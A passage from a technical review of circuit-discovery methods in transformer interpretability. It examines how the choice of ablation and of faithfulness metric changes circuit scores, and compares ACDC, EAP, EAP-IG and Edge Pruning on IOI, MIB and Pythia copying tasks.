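Zero ablation removes both signals, while mean ablation removes only the one about John. Ablation names aren't standard across papers. Li and Janson distinguish resample ablation from counterfactual ablation, as the table does, but most circuit papers use "resample" for any replacement taken from another prompt, including the corrupted prompt.

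Li and Janson point out that ablation can delete information the model needs and can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, report a clear case in a model that had to choose which of three sports an athlete played. When they replaced all of the model's signals with averages, it had no information about the athlete and was right about a third of the time, as if guessing. When they instead used signals from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the model also had false information and was never right.

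Optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing. Li and Janson found that, for the median head or MLP block on IOI, it caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 89% as much as counterfactual ablation. When zero ablation makes a component look important, most of the loss may therefore come from the zeros.

The differences are also large for whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuit of 1,000 edges under each ablation. Compared with optimal ablation, the loss was about 1.5 times as high with counterfactual ablation, 2.6 times with mean ablation and 8.3 times with resample ablation. So how much of the behaviour 1,000 edges seem to explain depends heavily on how one ablates the other edges.

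Li and Janson also argue that optimal ablation is the best test because it is the only one under which the hand-made circuits score well. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size as the hand-made one has a loss only 29% lower. Under the other ablations, even circuits smaller than the hand-made one have losses 84–85% lower. But this argument works only if the hand-made circuits contain the right parts, which such a test should help to establish.

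*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation. It acknowledges that averages can put the model in an unnatural state, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation that the model relies on, but says that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than patching from a paired prompt. The paired prompt shares most of its words with the original, so a component that carries the shared information can be left out of the circuit without reducing measured performance.

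### The hand-made IOI circuit, rescored

Miller and colleagues tested how much these choices affect the score of a fixed circuit. They also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same methods.

Their main case was the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced by hand. The original score was 87%, meaning that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages. They had also specified the word positions at which each head matters, and they ablated the circuit's heads everywhere else. Miller and colleagues changed these settings one at a time:

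- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With word positions specified, the median was well over 100%, although this version comes closest to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.
- Using signals from other prompts instead of averages lowered the score. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated heads but not when they ablated edges.
- Ignoring word positions lowered the score.
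- Computing the averages from more prompts raised the score.

The score also depended on the test prompts. Among prompts in which John gives the apple, those that begin "John and Mary" scored higher than those that begin "Mary and John". Miller and colleagues argue that a score above 100% or below 0% would have made the original team much less confident in the circuit, and might have led them to include different edges.

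A second experiment used a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so the correct circuit was known. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the characters' positions, which are the same in every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the edge, but resample ablation replaces the positions with identical ones, so the edge is unnecessary.

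Conmy and colleagues included this edge in the reference circuit, but the three discovery methods they tested used or approximated resample ablation, and none fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the reference circuit and made all three methods score edges, after which all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The methods had appeared to fail because the reference circuit did not match the way they searched for it. On this task, the corrected comparison gave no reason to prefer any of the three.

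The choice of ablation can also determine whether a study finds an effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their Pythia circuits had a slight advantage on words from the frequency band used for discovery under resample ablation, but not under zero ablation. They attribute the advantage to resampling, but their results don't show that resampling created it. With zero ablation, the circuits in the three largest models barely worked, which left almost no room for an advantage. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 percentage points, though not statistically significant, compared with 2 to 3 under resample ablation.

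### Whole components or selected edges

Some studies select edges but then test whole components, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation. If any of a component's outgoing edges is selected, the test keeps all of them. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges.

The two tests can cover very different circuits. In GPT-2 small, 409 edges leave a first-layer head, and a source-level test would keep all of them if any one were selected. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to convert circuits made of components into equivalent sets of edges. In one small model, the published circuit listed 30 edges, but reproducing its behaviour took 587.

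In the Pythia study, the core of edges shared by all five word conditions was more accurate at source level than at edge level, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. In Pythia-1.4B, the core was about 12% accurate at edge level and 97% at source level. The complete circuits in the four larger models already averaged 88–96% at edge level on their own words, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 12 points. Source-level evaluation therefore inflates accuracy most for incomplete circuits, which are the most important ones to detect.

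Keeping extra edges can lower the score. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues got a lower logit difference when they ablated whole heads than when they ablated edges, even though ablating heads leaves more connections intact. Some of the extra connections presumably reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

### Four ways to measure the output

Most papers measure the output by logit difference, KL divergence over all possible next words, probability difference (the right answer's probability minus the wrong one's), or accuracy, which depends only on whether the right answer scores higher than the alternatives.

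These measures can disagree about the same two circuits, as in this invented example.

| | Full model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "John" | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Logit difference | 3.91 | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Probability difference | 0.588 | 0.294 | 0.540 |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Prefers "Mary" to "John" | yes | yes | yes |

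Circuit A halves the probability of both names, so their ratio and the logit difference stay the same. A therefore gets a perfect score on logit difference, while circuit B keeps only 59% of the full model's value. B does much better on probability difference and KL divergence, and the two circuits have the same accuracy.

The logit difference suits a question about how the model chooses between two names. But it doesn't measure the total probability assigned to names, which is much lower in circuit A than in the full model. KL divergence includes that drop, along with any change in the probabilities of words unrelated to the task.

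### When the full model barely has a preference

Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, so an error of a given size changes the score much more when the full model's effect is close to zero. For example, say a circuit's logit difference differs from the full model's by 1.00 on each of two prompts, with all values measured relative to the fully ablated model. On the first prompt, the full model has a logit difference of 4.00 and the circuit has 3.00, so faithfulness is 0.75. On the second, the full model has 0.05 and the circuit has 1.05, so faithfulness is 21.

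Averaging the two ratios gives 10.9. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 4.05 / 4.05, a perfect score of 1.00, because the errors cancel out. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. When Miller and colleagues instead computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, the IOI circuit scored substantially higher. Some prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

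Wu and colleagues examined these extreme values using unfaithfulness, the distance between faithfulness and 1. To rule out averaging over prompts as the cause, they found a separate circuit for each prompt. For one subject-verb template in GPT-2 small, most circuits of about 826 edges had low unfaithfulness, but one prompt's circuit reached 20. For that prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 at a larger size.

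Wu and colleagues used the probability difference, which lies between −1 and 1, so the gap between circuit and model can't exceed 2. An unfaithfulness of 80 is therefore possible only if the full model's effect is at most 0.025. Across prompts, unfaithfulness tended to be highest where the full model's effect was smallest, even though the gap also tended to be smaller on those prompts.

They also explain why ratios tend to be poor when effects are small. When the model has a strong preference, a few important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges change little. When the preference is weak, the minor edges make up a larger share of the total effect, so a circuit with a fixed number of edges leaves out more of that effect. They conclude that the variation between prompts is largely benign and that scoring should be more lenient where the model's effect is small.

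This is convincing for a score of 20 or 80, which is a poor measure of how far the circuit's output is from the model's. But a small gap still matters when the model's top answers are nearly tied, because it can reverse the answer. A lenient score would give such reversals little weight.

The ratio can also exceed 1 when its denominator is not close to zero, if a circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer. MIB's CPR rewards this and can exceed 1 as a result, while CMD penalises it. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.30 at every size below the full model, and another's have 0.95. On MIB's grid, their CPRs are 1.22 and 0.96, and their CMDs are 0.22 and 0.04. The first method ranks higher on CPR but lower on CMD, where smaller values are better.

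Mueller and colleagues consider both scores valid, but for different goals, so a method that does better on one won't necessarily do better on the other. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD to compare an attribution method called RelP with earlier methods. A better CMD score would show that RelP's circuits match the full model's behavior more closely, not that they perform the task better.

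### Does the higher score go to the better circuit?

Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness scores can be used to pick the better of two circuits of the same size. They scored the circuits by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer or, for Greater-Than, a valid year. They call a pair misranked when the circuit with the better KL score does worse on this second test.

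They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask method called Edge-SP with 30 seeds on each of 14 tasks, 1,680 runs in total. The table covers the four tasks with hand-made circuits and compares only circuits found by the same method. The figures in brackets are the average loss, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit in a misranked pair.

| Method | Misranked, resample | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero |
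|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs, or fewer if some are tied. The scores under resample ablation do clearly better, and most of their mistakes are small. With 100 test prompts, an agreement rate of 98% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so for many of these pairs the second test's order may itself be wrong. This probably affects EAP-IG most, because its circuits averaged 98.1% on IOI and 99.7% on Greater-Than, which leaves few real differences to rank.

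The failures with zero ablation are more serious. Geng and colleagues also made circuits without any search, by swapping some of a known circuit's edges for others. On Greater-Than, scores under zero ablation misranked 53.4% of these circuit pairs, slightly worse than chance, with an average loss of 25.5 points. However, some of the disagreement comes from the experiment's design, because the second test always used resample ablation, even when the scores came from zero ablation.

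Changing the output measure made little difference. Under resample ablation, the share of pairs from discovery runs on the four tasks that were misranked was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with the probability difference. Across all three ablations, all three measures ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.5% of comparisons, but only 0.9% of comparisons had both this result and a loss of five points or more.

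Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and ablation changes those signals. One circuit may perform better under ablation than another without being closer to the original computation. To test this, they restored some of the original signals outside the circuits for 100 misranked pairs. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 of these, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

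The result is strong evidence that the ranking of two circuits can depend on a few signals outside them. It is weaker evidence that restoring signals shows which circuit is better, because the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and a similar search might also have overturned many correct rankings.

The table compares only runs of the same method. Its percentages suggest that a researcher who runs a method 30 times and publishes the circuit with the highest score may not be publishing the best one. They don't show how often faithfulness ranks two methods in the wrong order.

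### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, largely the same team (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) asked whether circuits reproduce a model's errors as well as its right answers. They generated 100,000 IOI prompts, and GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of them. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts but reproduce none of its errors.

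The tested circuits come close to this. Under mean ablation, they gave the same answer as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Guessing between the two names would reproduce half of the model's errors. The circuits reproduced fewer than that, so they usually correct the model's mistakes. The table also shows how their faithfulness, based on the logit difference, changes with the ablation.

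| IOI circuit | Size | Faithfulness: mean | Faithfulness: resample | Faithfulness: optimal | Errors reproduced, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 | 15%, 41%, 10% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 | 12%, 25%, 8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 | 42%, 51%, 44% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 | 11%, 18%, 15% |

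Edge Pruning's circuits score furthest from 1 under mean ablation and closest to 1 under resample ablation. The hand-made circuit scores second closest under mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used to evaluate it, and furthest under resample ablation. Edge Pruning trains with signals from corrupted prompts, and Zhang and colleagues chose the sizes of the Edge Pruning and EAP-IG circuits by their faithfulness under resample ablation. So a circuit may look best under the ablation used to develop it. The circuits differ too much in size to rank the methods from the table, and EAP-IG's lead on errors could come from keeping about 20 times as many edges as the other automated circuits.

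ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all used KL divergence here to match the model's full output during discovery, but their circuits still failed to reproduce many of the model's errors. The model makes so few errors on IOI that they contribute little to the average divergence. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in ACDC, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on the model's correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

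Models tend to make errors when two answers are nearly tied, and any circuit is more likely to change the answer in those cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers that the model had chosen by equally small margins. On a set of science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, circuits with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of all right answers, but only 46.7% of the close right answers and 54.9% of the errors. Close decisions explain the whole gap between right answers and errors on these questions. On IOI, a gap remained after matching the margins for every circuit they tested.

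They then repaired the hand-made circuit by adding heads at 63 combinations of head and word position. On 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Similar random additions reached at most 41.3%, and biasing the output towards the wrong name reached 20.4%. The repaired circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its right answers. Its overall agreement with the model therefore rose by only about 0.1 percentage points, so a score averaged over all prompts would barely reflect the improvement on errors.

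Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with the equivalent for "snack", the circuit switched back to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors. The original circuit explains how the model finds the right name but not how an irrelevant word can lead it to the wrong one.

### When a different question is a good answer

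The usual defence of these conflicting scores is that each is valid for a different question. For IOI, Miller and colleagues say that zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include the part of the model that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if the circuit only has to choose the right name once the model expects one. On this view, Edge Pruning's 1.486 and 1.002 measure performance in two different situations, so they don't contradict each other.

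This defence works for a comparison if the paper states its question, tests both methods under the same conditions and limits its claim to those conditions. For example, if method B does better under mean ablation, it can still be true that method A finds circuits that better preserve the logit difference under resample ablation, but not that A finds better circuits in general. Running both methods through the same test is not enough if only one of them used that ablation during its search.

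Some choices, such as the number of prompts used to compute an average, don't change the question being asked about the model. A smaller sample only estimates the same average less accurately. Source-level evaluation is a valid test of a circuit made of components, but it can't show that the selected edges are sufficient.

The defence also only partly answers Geng and colleagues. KL divergence and agreement on the answer are different measures, so some conflict between them is expected. But if a paper uses KL divergence to argue that its circuit better reproduces the model's answers, lower agreement with those answers under the same ablation counts against the claim.

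A large enough lead can hold under several ablations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks in GPT-2 small for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, and compares its ranking of candidate heads with one based on ablating heads one at a time. Each ranking is scored by AUC, the probability that a real backup head ranks above a head that isn't one. Across ablations with zeros, averages, values from other prompts and random noise, the new method scored 0.941–0.974 and the older, one-at-a-time method scored 0.603–0.753. The older method's score varied by 0.15 depending on the ablation, but its best score was still 0.19 below the new method's worst.

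## Did EAP improve on ACDC, and EAP-IG on EAP?

ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all appeared in 2023 and 2024, and most later papers use at least one of them as a baseline. The original papers reported that ACDC and EAP recovered circuits people had found by hand, that EAP-IG found more faithful circuits, and that Edge Pruning found smaller ones. Because these are different tests, the results can't be used to rank the four methods. If EAP beats ACDC on overlap with the hand-found circuits and EAP-IG beats EAP on faithfulness, EAP-IG could still lose to ACDC on either measure.

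### ACDC and the hand-made circuits

Conmy and colleagues used hand-made circuits as answer keys. They ran each method at many thresholds and, at each one, measured the share of the key's edges that the method found and the share of all other edges that it included by mistake. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is 1 for a perfect ranking of the edges and about 0.5 for a random one.

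ACDC's best-known result is for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, where ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in the hand-made circuit. The match is striking, but it is for a single circuit. Greater-Than was also a favourable task because, in Miller and colleagues' survey of seven circuit studies, the method behind its hand-made circuit is the closest to ACDC's. Both methods replace signals outside the circuit with corrupted values at every word position. The test behind the hand-made IOI circuit replaced signals with averages at chosen positions, so ACDC could miss some of that circuit's edges without making a mistake.

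Conmy and colleagues also compared ACDC with two older methods, Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask, and Head Importance Scoring, which uses gradients. Both score whole components. To get edges, the team included every edge whose two components both scored highly enough. But two heads can both be important when the edge between them isn't, so this conversion could prevent the older methods from ranking the edges correctly.

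Miller and colleagues reran the comparison with all three methods scoring edges and an answer key that matched the ablation. All three recovered the compiled circuits perfectly, so the claim that ACDC can find known circuits holds. But the tie means this test can't show that ACDC finds them better than the older methods, and it removes some of the original evidence for that advantage.

### EAP's higher average

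Syed and colleagues used the same kind of test and reported that EAP had a higher AUC than other methods, including ACDC, when averaged over all tasks. EAP may still have done worse on some tasks. The test also has the same problem with the answer keys, since EAP could score higher by agreeing more with the particular ablation that produced a hand-made circuit.

AUC is also a weak test of small circuits. Suppose a hand-made circuit has 300 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, and at some threshold a method finds 90% of them and includes only 5% of the others. That result looks excellent on the curve, but the method's circuit has 270 correct edges and about 1,610 incorrect ones. Correct edges can outnumber incorrect ones only in the first 1% of the curve's horizontal axis, so a method can do badly there and still have a high AUC.

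A high overlap with the hand-made circuit doesn't guarantee that a circuit works, as Hanna and colleagues showed with an EAP circuit for IOI. EAP's higher average AUC is therefore evidence that it recovers hand-made circuits better than ACDC, but the original comparison doesn't show whether EAP's circuits are more faithful than ACDC's.

### From overlap to faithfulness

When Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG, they compared circuits by faithfulness instead of the older test, overlap with the components of hand-made circuits. On tasks in GPT-2 small that included IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's. Both methods' circuits had high overlap with the hand-made ones, so the two methods would have looked about equally good by the older test.

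The comparison between EAP and EAP-IG is fairer than the one between EAP and ACDC, because EAP and EAP-IG differ only in where they take the gradient. Both score every edge separately and can use the same rule to build a circuit from the scores. But GPT-2 small is one old model, so the useful reruns are on other models, tasks and prompts.

### MIB, column by column

MIB supplies many of those. Mueller and colleagues tested EAP and two versions of EAP-IG on 11 combinations of task and model. Besides IOI, the tasks are two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object (MCQA), and grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a challenge set. GPT-2 small is in only one combination because it can't do the other tasks.

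They conclude that EAP-IG-inputs, the version that blends the model's inputs, does best on average on both CPR and CMD, though other methods remain competitive. The table gives the scores reported by Arad and colleagues and the number of prompts in the private test set.

| Task and model | Test prompts | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG-inputs | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 1,000 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
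| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1,000 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 1,000 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 1,000 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 2,000 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 50 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 2B | 50 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 8B | 50 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
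| ARC easy, Gemma-2 2B | 1,188 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 8B | 1,188 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 8B | 586 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

On CPR, where higher is better, EAP-IG-inputs wins all 11 comparisons, by margins ranging from 0.05 on MCQA in Llama to 1.91 on IOI in Gemma. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, one or the other would win all 11 about one time in a thousand. The comparisons aren't independent, since the same models and tasks recur, but the result is still unlikely to be due to chance.

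On CMD, where lower is better, EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP in four of 11 comparisons, ties in four and loses in three. It averages 0.068 to EAP's 0.075, but only because of IOI in Qwen. Without that result, EAP would lead with 0.068 to 0.073. Two of the three losses are on MCQA, which has only 50 test questions, so the evidence for EAP is weak too. On GPT-2 small, the model in the original paper, the two methods tie.

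CPR and CMD may disagree because MIB ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so a score with the wrong sign harms only CPR. EAP's result on IOI in Qwen fits this explanation. Its CPR of 0.26 is barely above the 0.25 that a method gets when its circuits recover nothing, yet its CMD of 0.15 is far better than the 0.72 for random circuits. EAP seems to have found many of the edges that matter in Qwen but given them scores with the wrong sign. Averaging the gradient over several points could correct such errors, because the gradient at one point can have the opposite sign to the overall change.

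However, a circuit can have a high CPR without resembling the model. EAP-IG-inputs scores above 1 in nine of the 11 rows, which means that its circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, on average across MIB's circuit sizes. It is clearly better than EAP at finding edges that help with the task, but the two methods are about even on how closely their circuits match the model.

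### How large is the gap compared with other choices?

MIB reports one score per method in each column, except for the random circuits, which it averages over three seeds. We therefore can't compare the gaps between methods with the spread across runs. But Mueller and colleagues varied some of the settings, which often changed CMD by more than the gap between EAP and EAP-IG.

When EAP used averages instead of counterfactual signals during its search, its mean CMD over the 11 columns rose from 0.075 to 0.19. This increase is about 16 times the difference between EAP and EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues expected the counterfactual version to do better because MIB also uses counterfactual signals to test the circuits. A comparison between one method using averages and another using counterfactual signals would therefore mostly measure the effect of the ablation choice.

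EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP on CPR in all 11 columns, but EAP-IG-activations, which blends internal signals, does so in only seven. EAP-IG-activations has the best or joint-best CMD of the three methods in seven columns, but on the easy ARC questions in Llama its CMD is 0.30, against 0.11 for both EAP and EAP-IG-inputs. That difference of 0.19 is larger than the gap between EAP and EAP-IG-inputs in any column.

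MIB also tests integrated gradients on whole components, by running attribution patching with and without averaging the gradients. Averaging improved CMD in ten of the 11 columns, and it improved CPR in eight and tied in two. These circuits are much worse than the edge circuits, partly because including a component includes all its outgoing edges, but the two methods differ only in the gradient. The CMD result for edges may be weak partly because EAP left little room for improvement, since its CMD was already 0.04 or lower in four columns.

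### The model with a known circuit

Researchers can test methods without relying on a hand-made circuit by training a model to use a circuit they have chosen, as Gupta and colleagues did in a 2024 benchmark called InterpBench. Mueller and colleagues followed their example and trained a model that performs IOI with a known circuit. They scored each method by AUC, which here is roughly the probability that an edge from the true circuit ranks above an edge from outside it.

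| Method | AUC on the known circuit |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, averages as ablation | 0.78 |
| Uniform Gradient Sampling | 0.74 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.02 below EAP, though it scored above EAP on CPR. The difference is probably too small to mean anything. Random scores should give an AUC of about 0.5, but their average over three seeds was 0.44. Unless that shortfall comes from the way the benchmark draws the curve, it suggests that chance alone can move a score on this one model by several hundredths. The order of the five methods between 0.71 and 0.81 is probably not meaningful either.

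It is much stranger that exact patching does worse than random scores on this model, while EAP and EAP-IG do well. Exact patching measures each edge's effect directly, and the other two exist to approximate it. Its results elsewhere are mixed. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it has a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02, better than either approximation. On IOI in Qwen, its CMD is 0.49, compared with 0.15 for EAP and 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs.

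Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons for exact patching's low score. They ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it measures each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. These reasons could explain a mediocre score, but not one this far below chance. Using fewer examples adds noise, which pulls an AUC towards 0.5. EAP and EAP-IG also measure edges one at a time, and they score above 0.7.

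A systematic error seems more likely. For example, if the ranking used signed scores and many edges in the true circuit had negative effects, exact patching would rank them below edges with no effect. Reversing a ranking with an AUC of 0.28 gives 0.72, about the same as EAP's. Checking the signs on this model would quickly test this guess.

In Qwen, the exact patching effects produced worse circuits than either approximation did. The usual argument for EAP-IG is that averaging gradients brings its scores closer to the exact effects and therefore produces better circuits. Unless the smaller number of examples explains the Qwen result, a closer approximation can't be the whole reason EAP-IG does well.

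### Fewer edges at similar accuracy

CPR and CMD average over many circuit sizes. EAP and EAP-IG can also be compared by how many edges their circuits need to do the task. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trains models to perform a behaviour through fewer edges, and uses EAP and EAP-IG on the original models as baselines. The comparison covers four tasks in eight models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen3-4B, with three seeds each. The tasks are IOI, subject-verb agreement, repeating a word pair from earlier in the prompt, and completing Python documentation.

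For each method, Senthil Kumar selected the smallest circuit whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the full graph's. On average (geometric mean over the 96 runs), EAP's circuits were 18.4 times as large as the circuits in the retrained models, and EAP-IG's were 8.1 times as large. EAP therefore needed about 2.3 times as many edges as EAP-IG for similar accuracy.

This is good evidence for EAP-IG because it comes from a paper that wasn't promoting either method, and it covers more models than MIB does. The paper gives no confidence interval comparing EAP with EAP-IG, so the factor of 2.3 could come mostly from a few tasks or models. Senthil Kumar also reimplemented both methods, and this version of EAP-IG blends the signals on the edges instead of the input embeddings. On a small graph of 325 edges, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.545 with the effects of exact patching.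 The scores therefore partly track those effects, but this doesn't show that the code matches the original.

Together with MIB, this supports the claim that EAP-IG improves on EAP at finding circuits that do the task. EAP-IG finds edges that help task performance more, and it needs fewer of them. But MIB's CMD scores don't show that EAP-IG's circuits also reproduce the full model more closely than EAP's do.

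### ACDC against EAP-IG on a copying task

MIB's baselines don't include ACDC, so the benchmark can't show whether EAP or EAP-IG improved on it. The best direct comparison comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who were studying whether circuits depend on word frequency and ran EAP-IG as a check on their ACDC results. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. They ran EAP-IG on the same 15 prompt sets per model as ACDC and kept as many edges as ACDC had.

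| Model | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy, same size | EAP-IG size needed for half the model's accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy at that size | Jaccard index, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.42 | 0.24 | 1.5 times ACDC's | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.92 | 0.15 | 2 times | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.96 | 0.09 | 3 times | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.93 | 0.06 | 3 times | 0.58 | 0.36 |
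| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 5 times | 0.60 | 0.28 |

In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits are 88–96% accurate and EAP-IG's are 2–15%. (The paper's text gives 79–99% for ACDC, but that range matches its figures for how well circuits transfer between word frequencies.) Rerunning either method is unlikely to close a gap of more than 75 percentage points. ACDC's accuracy barely changed between draws of the prompts, even when most of the edges in its circuits changed.

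The comparison favours ACDC in one respect. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose ACDC's threshold by looking for small circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, then tested EAP-IG at the resulting size. But this choice can't explain why EAP-IG also does worse at larger sizes. In Pythia-1.4B, it reaches an accuracy of 0.60 with five times as many edges as ACDC needs for 0.88.

### What might explain the reversal

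Several things differ between this experiment and the ones in which gradient methods did well, and nobody has changed them one at a time.

The rule for building the circuit is an obvious possible cause of the gap. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the highest-scoring edges without checking that they formed connected paths, and they warn that this can produce circuits that don't function. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by building their circuits backwards from the output. Rebuilding the Pythia circuits that way from the existing scores would show how much of the gap is due to the rule.

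The implementation may also differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe their plain EAP as a single gradient taken with every edge mask at zero, and their EAP-IG as the same procedure averaged over ten steps. This seems closer to blending the signals on the edges than to blending the inputs, as Hanna and colleagues did. If so, their EAP-IG is not the version that won every CPR comparison in MIB.

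The copying task and MIB also measure success differently. In the copying task, a circuit gets credit only if it ranks the right word above every other word in the vocabulary. In MIB, faithfulness rises gradually with the logit difference between two answers. A circuit that restores half of the logit difference scores 0.5 in MIB but could have near-zero accuracy at copying. ACDC prunes by KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, which is closer to the copying task's measure than to MIB's.

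The larger Pythia circuits keep only 2.8–12.3% of the edges, and circuits that small contribute little to MIB's averages. EAP-IG could therefore be poor at finding small circuits and still score very well on MIB.

The search methods could also explain the difference. When two edges carry the same information, ACDC keeps one of them, but EAP-IG scores every edge in the intact model and may drop both. This would hurt EAP-IG most in models with many alternative routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues think that larger Pythia models have more of these routes, and when EAP-IG's circuits are the same size as ACDC's, their accuracy falls steadily as the models grow.

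Senthil Kumar ran a control that removes edges in rounds, using EAP-IG scores recomputed after each accepted cut, without changing the model's weights. If one-off scoring were the main weakness, this should give much smaller circuits than ordinary EAP-IG. The circuits were only about 9% smaller over all tasks. They were about a third smaller on the word-pair task, which is most like copying, but about 28% larger on IOI. Rescoring edges as the circuit shrinks seems to help with copying, but not nearly enough to explain the Pythia results.

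Senthil Kumar also ran ACDC on the two smallest graphs, which cover eight of the 32 combinations of task and model. When circuits had to keep at least 90% of the full model's accuracy, ACDC found the smallest circuit among the methods without retraining in only one run. The control that repeats the scoring usually found the smallest, so this count doesn't show whether ACDC beat EAP-IG. But it suggests that ACDC's large lead on Pythia may not carry over to other settings, even for tasks that involve copying.

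The evidence therefore doesn't show that EAP finds better circuits than ACDC. EAP's circuits overlapped more on average with hand-made ones, but ACDC scored far higher than EAP's successor on one task, and each result depends on choices that favoured the winner. Running ACDC on the two smallest models in MIB, with the same prompts and circuit sizes as the other methods, would be slow but give a much better answer.

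### Edge Pruning's smaller circuits

Bhaskar and colleagues claimed that Edge Pruning finds circuits in GPT-2 that are as faithful as those found by earlier methods but have less than half as many edges. They also reported that it perfectly recovered the circuits in two compiled models, and that it worked on CodeLlama-13B, which is more than 100 times the size of the models in earlier studies. The perfect recovery adds little to the comparison, since Miller and colleagues got perfect scores on compiled models with three older methods.

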